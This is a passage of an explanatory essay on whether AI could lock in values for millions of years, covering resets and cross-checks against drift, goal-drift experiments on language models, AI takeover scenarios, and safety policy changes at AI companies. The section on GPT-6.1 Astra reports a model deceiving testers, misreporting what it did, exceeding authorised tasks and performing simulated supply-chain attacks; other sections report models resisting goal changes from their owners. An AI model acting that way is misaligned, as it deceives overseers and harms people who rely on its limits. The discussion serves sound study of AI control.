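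A dominant power might not have to wait that long. The printing press mattered because the princes and cities that converted to Protestantism were strong enough to resist. If one coalition had nearly all the weapons and could make as many loyal AI systems as it liked, a new technology could dislodge it only by giving its opponents an enormous advantage. Finnveden and colleagues also expect that well-designed AI systems could do practical work equally well whatever their ultimate goals. A society could then adopt a useful technology without adopting the values that had made it useful to someone else.

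Reaching that position safely would be difficult, because AGI would first make change much faster. A government with a 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI made wars, inventions and political movements happen ten times as quickly, and the risk rose in proportion, that government would last only about five years on average. Its leaders would have to become ten times better at preventing upheaval to be as safe as before.

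*AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to expect early investment in stability. Leaders who only wanted to survive their natural lifetimes might have to build strong systems for enforcing agreements and checking important AI systems. Once they had built these, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

### Internal rebellion

A ruler needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse to obey. Caplan observes in his lecture notes that almost all dictators in history have shared real power with others, and that a dictator who ignores those people risks a coup. Some rebels have won because the army joined them or stood aside, while others have won even though the government's supporters stayed loyal.

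AGI systems could do the work of the army, the police and the civil service, and produce the energy and goods these institutions need. If the systems truly shared the government's goal, nobody inside the government would be left to launch a coup, and a general strike would achieve nothing. Rebels would have to defeat the AI systems by force, and those systems could far outnumber them.

To show that AI could watch everyone, Finnveden and colleagues consider giving each person a full-time AI guard as capable as a human. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year. Watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times annual world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every decade. After 30 years at the slowest of those rates,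 the cost would fall to about $3 trillion a year, roughly 3% of today's world output.

They doubt that a dominant institution would need anything so extreme. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for parts of space it doesn't control. If the institution's goals allowed it, the public could still argue, vote and change the law, because preventing a violent overthrow doesn't require preventing all change. Their main doubt is about computer security, since a single successful hack might do far more damage in a world where one institution controls everything.

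### Why the remedies have to work together

Sandberg's result is an example of a general problem. When several independent dangers threaten an institution, removing one leaves the others. Suppose each of the four causes has a 0.5% chance of bringing a government down in any year. The total risk is about 2% a year, and the government lasts 50 years on average. Ending ageing alone would extend that to about 67 years. Even removing three causes would extend it only to 200 years.

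To last a million years on average, the government would have to keep each of the four rates down to about one in four million per year. The least effective remedy therefore limits how long the government lasts. A world government that has abolished ageing and finished inventing things, but still faces a 0.5% yearly risk of a coup, will probably fall within a few centuries.

However, the remedies overlap. Dominance helps against foreign enemies, disruptive inventions and rebels, and loyal AI systems help against every cause on the list. With both, all four rates might fall together, but most of the protection would disappear at once if the AI systems turned out to be unreliable.

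### Storing an aim in a mind

A government that nobody can overthrow might still drift from its founders' aim. Written rules are a poor defence against this, as waqf managers found when a founder's deed didn't cover a case. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the same point about the Bible, whose authors didn't write down enough for us to know what they would have thought about new technologies.

AGI would let founders leave behind a mind as well as a text. The mind could be a detailed copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that had spent years questioning the founders about difficult cases. When a new problem came up, later officials could start the stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

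The stored mind is a very large computer file, so preserving it is mostly an engineering problem. Suppose each bit, a single 0 or 1, has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. Over a billion years, a bit would have about a 0.4% chance of never flipping. But suppose the computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets them all each day to the value most of them have. An error would then last only if at least three of the five copies flipped on the same day. A petabyte of data, or about eight thousand trillion bits, would have a 99.99% chance of going a billion years without a lasting error.

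This calculation assumes that somebody keeps replacing worn-out machines and that bits flip independently. A meteorite that hit the computer would destroy all five copies at once. Founders could guard against this by keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that were lost. Then only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their case solid.

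### Resets and cross-checks

An AI system's values could change while it runs, even if the file that stores it stays intact. A system that manages anything has to learn new facts and habits. If its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as ours seem to be, what it learns might change them.

The proposed solution is to give most authority to AI systems that have learned little since their last test. Institutions could regularly restore systems to an earlier state. A system doing long research would need to remember more, so copies that had spent less time on the subject would check its work and approve each new design. Before a system took an important job, others would test its loyalty in simulated crises and try to read its goals directly from its internal computations.

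Tests can't cover every situation. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a system that behaves badly only when it sees the factors of a number too large for its testers to factor in practice. They suggest supervising the system closely whenever it encounters something that could not have appeared in a test. They also acknowledge that repeatedly resetting and testing minds that might be conscious could be seriously wrong.

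It's also hard to tell drift from learning. If a copy that has studied a problem for a year disagrees with the stored original, it may have lost its founders' values, or it may have understood how they apply. Finnveden and colleagues suggest checking whether the original would be sure, if given a fair summary, that the copy had broken a rule the original never wanted broken. Another warning sign would be if copies reached different conclusions only because they received the same arguments in a different order.

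### Majority votes and shared errors

An institution could also ask several copies to judge a case separately and follow the majority. Suppose each copy is wrong 1% of the time. With three independent copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

If five copies decide by majority vote, the result is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong, which happens about 0.001% of the time. Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate roughly thirtyfold, so a few dozen copies would make it negligible.

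But copies of the same mind are not independent. If they start with identical values and receive identical information, they may all make the same mistake, and a thousand votes would then be no more reliable than one. The last column below shows the case in which a tenth of each copy's errors are common to all the copies.

| Copies voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, a tenth of errors shared |
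|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 101 | practically 0% | 0.10% |

Adding voters beyond five copies makes almost no difference, because the copies still share errors, such as a flaw in the original mind or a misleading argument that every copy finds convincing.

Finnveden and colleagues recommend majority votes among copies of an AI only against drift that is effectively random. To make the copies less likely to share the same errors, they would give them different summaries of the evidence and let them argue with one another. This should help when the mistake comes from how someone presented the case, but it can't correct a fault that all the copies had from the start.

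If an argument still caused trouble, a cautious institution could choose a safe but inferior option and keep its systems away from that argument in future. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy, or stop all technological and social change so that its founders' values never had to be applied to anything new. That might well preserve the values, but it could be a terrible sacrifice. It could also eventually destroy the institution, if development stopped before it could leave Earth.

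*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that these methods together would more likely than not let an institution eliminate practically any internal drift it wanted to. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of this than of their claims about storage and defence, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They also assume that people will solve the alignment problem, the still unsolved problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend. A dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and the institution could test it for as long as it liked. If people don't solve the problem in time, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to take over, so the world still wouldn't carry on as before.

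### How long such an institution could last

Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster will destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation at about one in 10,000 this century, or about one in a million a year. AI systems should be safer still, because they can't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power through the years of darkness after a huge volcanic eruption.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so without making any progress. Over billions of years, it would have to move to other planets and might meet aliens at least as powerful as itself. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They put at least a 20% probability on such stability being feasible.

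They allow that hardly anyone may want to build an institution that its makers couldn't later change. They also accept that careful moral thought might lead everyone to similar conclusions, whatever values they started with. If so, only institutions that refused to think about ethics could preserve a wide variety of values.

### Lock-in escape velocity

People could build a million-year institution in stages. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, and then use the 20 to secure 40 more. If this continues, they have reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", and their control might last indefinitely even though they lacked the technology to make it permanent at the start.

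*AGI and Lock-in* gives several reasons why a gradual approach would be easier. Leaders could spread the cost over time and learn how to build more reliable AI systems as they went. They could also put off deciding exactly which values to preserve, so lock-in might not happen on any particular day.

Whether the process works depends on how the leaders' risk of losing control changes from one stage to the next. The table assumes that this risk is about 10% in the first stage, which lasts ten years, and that each later stage is twice as long as the one before.

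| What happens to the risk | Chance of surviving 5 stages (310 years) | Chance of surviving 20 stages (about 10 million years) | Chance of lasting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 1% a year | 4% | practically 0% | 0% |
| It stays at 10% a stage | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| It halves with each stage | 82% | 81% | 81% |

If the risk halves with each stage, most of the danger comes in the first few stages, and leaders who get through those will probably never lose control. If it stays at 10% a stage, they are certain to lose control eventually, but they still have about a one-in-eight chance of lasting ten million years because the stages become so long. Even in this case, the yearly risk must halve whenever the length of a stage doubles. If the yearly risk doesn't fall, the leaders do no better than an ordinary regime.

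MacAskill thinks people in power would probably try to entrench themselves if they could, since power helps with almost any goal. Even someone with decent values might think it reckless not to, if the alternative was a later takeover by fascists. Rulers have tried this before. Stalin killed about a million people between 1936 and 1938 to remove any opposition, and the First Emperor's officials burned books for the same purpose.

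Sandberg's data suggest that such methods work for a while. A new dictator is in great danger at first, but the danger falls as he gets rid of his competitors. It then slowly rises again, partly because he ages. Dictators may therefore already go through the early stages of MacAskill's process before something interrupts it. But Sandberg also found that without ageing they would last only about four years longer on average, so new technology would have to protect them from their colleagues as well as from ageing.

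## Whether AI systems can hold an aim steady

MacAskill's staged route to lock-in works only if AI systems keep serving the aim their makers gave them. The economist Robin Hanson doubts they would. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that being able to live forever does not give a system stable values or power over its rivals.

### Hanson's objections

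Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can also last indefinitely, but its values change too, and old programs gradually stop working. Some people expect AGI to keep its values in a separate module that learning wouldn't touch, but Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt this.

Hanson also denies that immortality brings dominance. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete constantly. To impose its values everywhere, one power would first have to get far ahead of the rest. Hanson thinks MacAskill offers only one scenario for this, in which a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and Hanson finds it unlikely. Even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

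Values might also settle without a takeover, if competition continued until the fittest values became the most common. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit this competition and give people time to reflect. Hanson guesses that such institutions would make values converge much faster than competition would, and says MacAskill doesn't consider that danger.

The objections about dominance are easier to answer, given MacAskill's later arguments about fast-growing leads and strong defences. Even if a lock-in could last no more than a billion years, that would still be 200,000 times as long as recorded history. The objection about changing values is harder to answer, because every route to lock-in requires something to stay the same.

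### What an exact copy can preserve

A firm's values change partly because its people leave. An institution run by AI systems could reset a copy of a system to an earlier state and ask what it would have done, or test many identical copies before deploying one. A firm can't do either with its staff. Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in risks, gives the example of North Korea, whose regime tried to keep its ideology intact but changed somewhat with each new leader's personality, health and competence. An AI system in charge of a country could remain the same system however often its owners replaced the hardware.

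This answers Hanson's point about firms and cities well, but his point about software less well. When an old program stops working, its code is often intact, but the machines and other programs around it have changed.

If the founders of a state in 1790 had stored an AI system with the aim of protecting the privacy of citizens' letters, error correction could have preserved that system exactly. But to be useful today, the system would have to learn about email, location tracking and brain scans, and decide which of them the aim covers. Error correction can't check those decisions, because the stored file contains no correct answer to compare them with.

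Resetting the system would also erase everything it had learned. Formation Research therefore lists regular restarts among the ways to *end* a lock-in, since a ruler that repeatedly loses its knowledge of current conditions may lose control. Its other suggestions include adding random noise to a system's internal settings and designing systems to wear out. It acknowledges that a built-in restart would fail if the system could redesign itself.

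An institution that resets its AI systems therefore has to pass on some record of what earlier copies learned and did. Experiments with current language models give some idea of how well an aim survives this handover.

### Goals under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They instructed each model in writing either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served only one of these goals. They then gave the model simulated emails and news articles that argued for the other goal but never ordered it to change.

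The drift score is the share of the budget that a model invested in line with its goal when nobody applied pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2, and the maximum is 1.

When the instructions only stated the goal, models told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 simulated quarters, and models told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The two more capable models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored highest on the profit goal. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore emissions removed nearly all the drift. The models may therefore have treated the investors' complaints as a legitimate part of the job, as many human fund managers would.

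In a harder test, the models were told to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profits. Sonnet didn't buy a single wrong stock in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell stocks it already held. The other models also drifted more by keeping old investments than by making bad new ones.

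To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift fell sharply in most cases, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main problem. When they replaced the models' own past replies with nonsense, drift grew with the amount of nonsense. This suggests that models tend to copy whatever pattern they find in their record, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

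### Fresh copies with an old record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and explicit instructions. Over 30 quarters, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift. Each model then took over the fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and ran it for ten quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini generally drifted further. Claude and Gemini versions that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the right goal, and in the longest goal-switching test only GPT-5.1 did.

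An institution that relies on resets to correct drift in an AI system's aims may find that the drift returns. A fresh copy has its original values, but it needs its predecessor's record to continue a long task, and that record alone can be enough to pass on the drift.

Suppose each copy works for 50 tasks before a reset and has a 0.1% chance of drifting on each task. If nothing carried over from one copy to the next, 4.9% of copies would have drifted by the time they were reset, and that share would never rise. The table shows what happens in the long run if a drifted copy's record can also mislead its successor.

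| Chance that a drifted copy's successor inherits the drift | Copies that end their shift drifted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 9.3% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 100% | 100% |

Resets work well unless inheritance is very likely. An institution could also have other systems check the records, or give new copies only a summary. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, describes evidence that compressing an agent's history to save space can silently erase part of it and so cause goal drift.

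The results also depend on the task. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, the models decided the order in which emergency room patients were treated and were told to put insured patients first. Most newer models followed this instruction under pressure, and all but Qwen3 largely recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini in the main test. A model that drifted from the instruction would have treated the sickest patients first, and many people would prefer that model because critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step.

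Some models were also hard to redirect. When the researchers changed the goal in the instructions from profits to emissions partway through, Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits. To correct a mistake, a developer needs a system that accepts a new goal from its owner but ignores one suggested by a misleading record, and these models did the reverse.

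Good average performance would not be enough for a lasting institution. *The Horizon Gap* describes Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of mistakes and rarely recovered. A full working memory did not seem to cause these failures.

Drift is also hard to detect. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says it builds up from actions that each look reasonable, so a check at the end may find it only after the agent has wasted a lot of work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers have no standard way to tell drift from acceptable adaptation. A military agent that changes its priorities may be responding appropriately to new intelligence, or it may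 have misread its orders. Storing an agent's commitments outside the model may help. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent abandoned its own plan at essentially every step once the experimenter removed its store of commitments, though the agents in that study completed none of their tasks.

All of these experiments test goals that someone gave a model in writing, over a simulated period of years at most. We can't infer from them the failure rate of a system built to last.

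### Changes from further training

A model's more general values depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed small Llama and Qwen models through the later stages of training. Most of the change in their values came very early, when the models learned to imitate example conversations. On one topic, the Llama model's probability of taking a neutral stance shifted by 0.38. Later training on which answers people prefer changed the models' values very little. The people who compiled the example conversations mainly wanted models to follow instructions better, but training the same model on different collections still produced different values.

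*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measured a more dangerous change. Its experiments trained two models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and it shifted them far more than correct advice did. According to the study, small changes may be noise. For example, suppose a model gives four misaligned answers out of 1,000 (0.4%) before training and nine out of 1,000 (0.9%) afterwards. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

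A maker could prevent this kind of drift by never training the model again. Error correction would then preserve its weights, but the model could learn about new things only from its records, where Menon and colleagues found it vulnerable.

### Entrenchment that nobody intends

AI could also entrench beliefs without anyone trying to preserve them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them, and learn them again from the people they have influenced. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes irreversibly entrenched, whether or not anyone powerful holds it.

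In the mathematical model, *N* − 1 users try to estimate a quantity. Each user makes noisy observations and also consults an AI, which combines all the users' opinions and reports the result. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

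Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Each time confidence travels from the users to the AI and back, the loop multiplies it by

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81, so the echo fades and the users eventually reach the truth as their observations accumulate. If both weights are 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, so the echo grows by 21% on every round trip while new observations keep arriving at the same rate. Early errors then outweigh everything users observe later, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a false answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has no chance of settling on the truth when the multiplier is above 1.

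A weight of 0.11 is not much trust, but large groups won't necessarily pass the threshold because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion also counteract the loop.

They then simulated the loop with 100 users and an AI authority, all played by the model GPT-4.1 nano. The four topics came from an online debating forum and included whether population decline would benefit future generations. On every topic, the users' views converged near one extreme. But the instructions specified how much the simulated users should trust the authority, and the users received no new evidence that could have corrected them.

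The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, whom they tracked individually, new versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

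Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Less variety in messages doesn't mean that people's beliefs have changed, since they may have started using the chatbot for other things. A year of data also can't show that anything is irreversible. If the loop turns out to be strong, it could preserve whatever beliefs were common when it began, without anyone having chosen them.

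### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A steady AI system would carry its makers' aims forward only if they kept those aims long enough to build it. The AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

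Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge after 29 months. It includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, was the policy's ninth version in less than three years.

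None of the usual causes of drift explains this. The company had not been conquered or passed to new leaders; its co-founder Dario Amodei was still chief executive. The change is better evidence for Hanson's point that competition continues. Anthropic could reply that its underlying aim was to make AI safer, and that pausing while less careful companies carried on might not have served that aim. But a pledge to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic had always kept the power to change the policy.

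Anthropic later did some of what it had promised in 2023, even though it had removed the promise. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies must slow down enough to develop AI safely.

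The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, and says that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. The new measures are voluntary, so Anthropic could drop them as it dropped the pledge. Amodei proposes laws that would require outside testing and limit the pace of development. Someone other than the company would then enforce the rules.

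One company's policy over three years is little evidence of how long a determined government could hold an aim, and no evidence of whether AI systems can. But an organisation that revises its own rules about every four months would have trouble deciding which version to give an AI system meant to last.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that testers had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

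Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks, and that OpenAI struggles to make a model push through obstacles while staying within its limits. The model therefore held to one of its makers' aims, completing the task, but sacrificed another, staying within its limits.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar problem in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It tested whether models would carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which slip malicious code into software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. In some runs the model reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and did it anyway. The attacks were simulations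 with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected this.

If OpenAI can't yet make a model reliably respect the limits of a single task, nobody is ready to entrust an AI system with a country's values for a thousand years. However, OpenAI found the fault by testing and held the model back, as *AGI and Lock-in* says a careful institution would.

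### Steadier systems with the wrong aims

The unreliability of current AI systems is a strong reason to doubt that anyone could deliberately lock in their values now, but only a weak reason to doubt that it will become possible. Models tested in the same simulated fund went from drifting badly to hardly drifting in less than a year, though the later tests also used clearer instructions. A newer model can also be worse, as GPT-6.1 Astra was.

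Developers may also get better at keeping an AI system's aim steady before they get better at choosing that aim. In the table, a group of AI systems that gains lasting control of a country is assumed to be equally likely to keep its aim whether or not its developers intended it.

| Chance that the systems keep their aim | Chance that it is the intended aim | Intended aim locked in | Unintended aim locked in |
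|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 3% |
| 90% | 40% | 36% | 54% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 9% |

AI systems that cannot hold an aim steady are unlikely to lock in anything. If engineers learned to make them steady before learning to give them the right aims, the systems would most likely entrench aims that nobody chose. Better alignment would reduce that danger, but it would also make deliberate lock-in easier for anyone who wanted it, including a dictator.

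## Whether durable control would be predictable influence

If engineers learn to build AI systems that keep their goals stable, someone could make a set of values last for millions of years, but it wouldn't follow that we can predictably improve the far future. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill sets three conditions that an effect must meet to avoid washing out: history could easily have gone differently without it, it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes the expected value of the far future.

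MacAskill matches these conditions to contingency, persistence and significance, but the last match is only approximate. Suppose a coup will put the world under one of two orders for a million years. One would be 10 units a year better than what we would otherwise have had, and the other 10 units a year worse. Either will look very significant in hindsight. But if the two are equally likely and nobody can tell which it will be, the expected gain is zero, and so is the significance under the version of the framework that MacAskill and colleagues offer for decisions under uncertainty.

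### What lock-in would supply

If AI lock-in worked, it would make influence persist. A reader commenting on MacAskill's summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a dictator. The reader argues that changes in technology, economies and populations cause much of the change in values. After a burst of AI-driven growth, all three should change far more slowly, so values should too.

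Schliesser objected in 2022 that the case for lock-in depended on the great powers agreeing to it, and he thought such agreement utopian at a time of rising climate stress. The argument in MacAskill's later essay depends less on agreement, because a country with a small lead in AI might outgrow everyone else.

Lasting control may determine less than it seems to, however. In a note to the collected Forethought essays, MacAskill says that even if the first owners of star systems could defend them forever, this would not by itself amount to lock-in, because ideas could still spread. Knowing who owned every star would therefore not be enough to predict what the owners would do with them.

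Lock-in can also increase contingency. Under the uncertainty definition, a feature locks in only if it could have turned out otherwise, although the uncertainty may come from things that nobody controls. A reform that arrives just before lock-in matters much more than it normally would. The merchant who endowed a school five years before the council would have built one added only five years of schooling. If the town's institutions had locked in during those five years, the council would never have built its school, and she would have added all 500 years.

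We can't tell from lock-in alone which acts make the future better. MacAskill's most direct argument on this point is that people who seize power over the whole world are more likely than most to be sadists or psychopaths, and that a dictator would also rule out compromises between people with different moral views. A reader of *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* is unsure that coups carried out with AI would be worse than the alternative. Past dictators had to outmanoeuvre many rivals, which favoured the ruthless, but a coup with AI might require less of this. Anyone who organises such a coup is still willing to take power from everyone else, so MacAskill's claim seems more likely than not, and although its historical support is limited, few claims about the far future's value have as much.

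### The ruler and everyone else

A ruler whose AI systems enforce the lock-in could predict her influence well, since she would choose the values and the systems would apply them. Everyone else could only try to affect who that ruler was or what she chose.

They would at least have a shorter period to forecast than Franklin did. In his summary, MacAskill gives a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, starts within ten years. But persuading governments and companies is hard even over ten years.

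Suppose a campaigner wants an AI project to adopt a rule protecting dissent. The table compares her with a ruler who already has lasting control and wants the same rule. The figures are invented, and the harm if the rule is a mistake is assumed to equal the benefit if it is right.

| | Ruler | Campaigner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that her effort decides whether the project adopts the rule | 100% | 2% |
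| Chance that the project gains lasting control | 100% | 10% |
| Chance that the rule then stays in force | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that she makes the rule last | 90% | 0.06% |
| Expected gain if she is 70% sure the rule is right, as a share of the good it could do | 36% | 0.024% |
| Expected gain if she is 50% sure | 0 | 0 |

The ruler has 1,500 times as much expected influence, but she needs to know what is good just as much as the campaigner does. If enough is at stake, the campaigner's 0.024% could still matter a great deal. Making the rule last longer increases the benefit if she is right and the harm if she is wrong.

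The 30% may be too high. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause after 29 months, and the effective altruists who funded OpenAI lost their seats on its board. Leaders with lasting control would face less pressure from competitors than Anthropic did, but fewer people could hold them to a promise.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists ways to keep society's options open, including delaying decisions about who owns space. Ord suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. MacAskill thinks an advocate could probably get the clause adopted with little opposition. He may be right, but only because governments don't expect to settle other stars soon. Once they expected to, the strongest of them would have strong reasons to repeal the clause or ignore it. The United States already lets its companies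 own what they extract from asteroids.

MacAskill's proposals can conflict with one another. A long lead in AI could let democratic countries slow down at the most dangerous moment, but it would also concentrate power. A single international project might end the race but create one extremely powerful body. MacAskill expects many of his ideas to prove misguided or even harmful. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he thinks the strongest argument against his view is doubt about whether such work can succeed.

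Foreseeing a danger doesn't guarantee influence over it either. MacAskill cites longtermists' early concern about pandemics as a point in their favour. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, replies that public health scholars had been warning of a severe respiratory pandemic since the mid-1990s, and that President Bush announced $7 billion for preparedness in 2005. This weakens the longtermists' claim to special foresight. Yet the world was still badly prepared for COVID-19, even though experts and a president had seen a pandemic coming many years ahead.

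### Would the American Founders have predicted it?

MacAskill says that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI systems then enforce liberal institutions, the American Founders will have had a predictable effect on the far future, in a direction they would have preferred.

The Founders didn't all want the same thing. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every constitution should expire after 19 years. An AI system that enforced the Constitution forever would defeat that principle, even if it protected every other liberty Jefferson cared about. MacAskill says only that the Founders' values have survived in a modified form, and some of the changes, such as the abolition of slavery, would have horrified several signers of the Constitution.

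A selection effect can also make founders look far-sighted. If China wins the race instead, the founders of its Communist Party will look just as far-sighted. Suppose 50 groups of founders each hoped that their principles would one day govern the world, and each had a one-in-50 chance. Exactly one group would succeed, and historians could credit it with foresight it didn't have.

MacAskill sometimes uses a weak standard of prediction. In another note in the Forethought collection, he says that many past acts had lasting effects of predictable value "given what we now know". His main example is early inventions, which made every later generation richer by bringing progress forward. But the inventors didn't have that knowledge, and a forecast has to use the information available at the time. Greaves and MacAskill also define the value that matters for longtermism relative to the information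 available at the time.

By that stricter standard, the Founders could predict only that a written constitution would help their principles outlast them. One of them might have reasoned that if anything ever settled the world's institutions permanently, he would want American ones to be among the candidates. But founders anywhere could have reasoned the same way, and they would have learned almost nothing about their chances from it. If AI carries liberal values into the far future, the Founders' part will have been mostly luck.

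People today are better placed, because they can describe how lock-in might happen and name some of the companies and governments that might cause it. They still have to judge which outcomes would be better.

### The comparison with AI takeover

MacAskill argues that anyone who wants to prevent AI takeover for the sake of the far future must think a human civilisation would be better than an AI one, because AI systems that took power from humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. He is replying to people who think such judgments are hopeless, and that longtermists should therefore work only on preventing catastrophes such as human extinction and AI takeover. By their own reasoning, they should leave takeover out. If they can judge that a human civilisation would be better, they have no obvious reason to refuse to compare a world dominated by the United States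 with one dominated by China.

Even the value of preventing extinction partly depends on such a comparison. MacAskill thinks there is at least an even chance that another species would rebuild civilisation on Earth if most other mammals survived us, and about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of space. On those figures, there is only about a one in four chance that our part of space would stay empty. If the replacements would be as good as us on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

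The argument succeeds against anyone who says that we can never compare civilisations. A sceptic has two better replies. She can oppose AI takeover because it might kill billions of people now, which requires no view about the far future. She can also say that she is much surer about one comparison than the other. Suppose she is 95% sure that human control would be better than AI control, but only 55% sure that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance. If the stakes are equal and she can reduce the chance of AI control or of Chinese dominance by the same amount, preventing AI control is worth nine times as much to her as preventing Chinese dominance (0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, against 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1).

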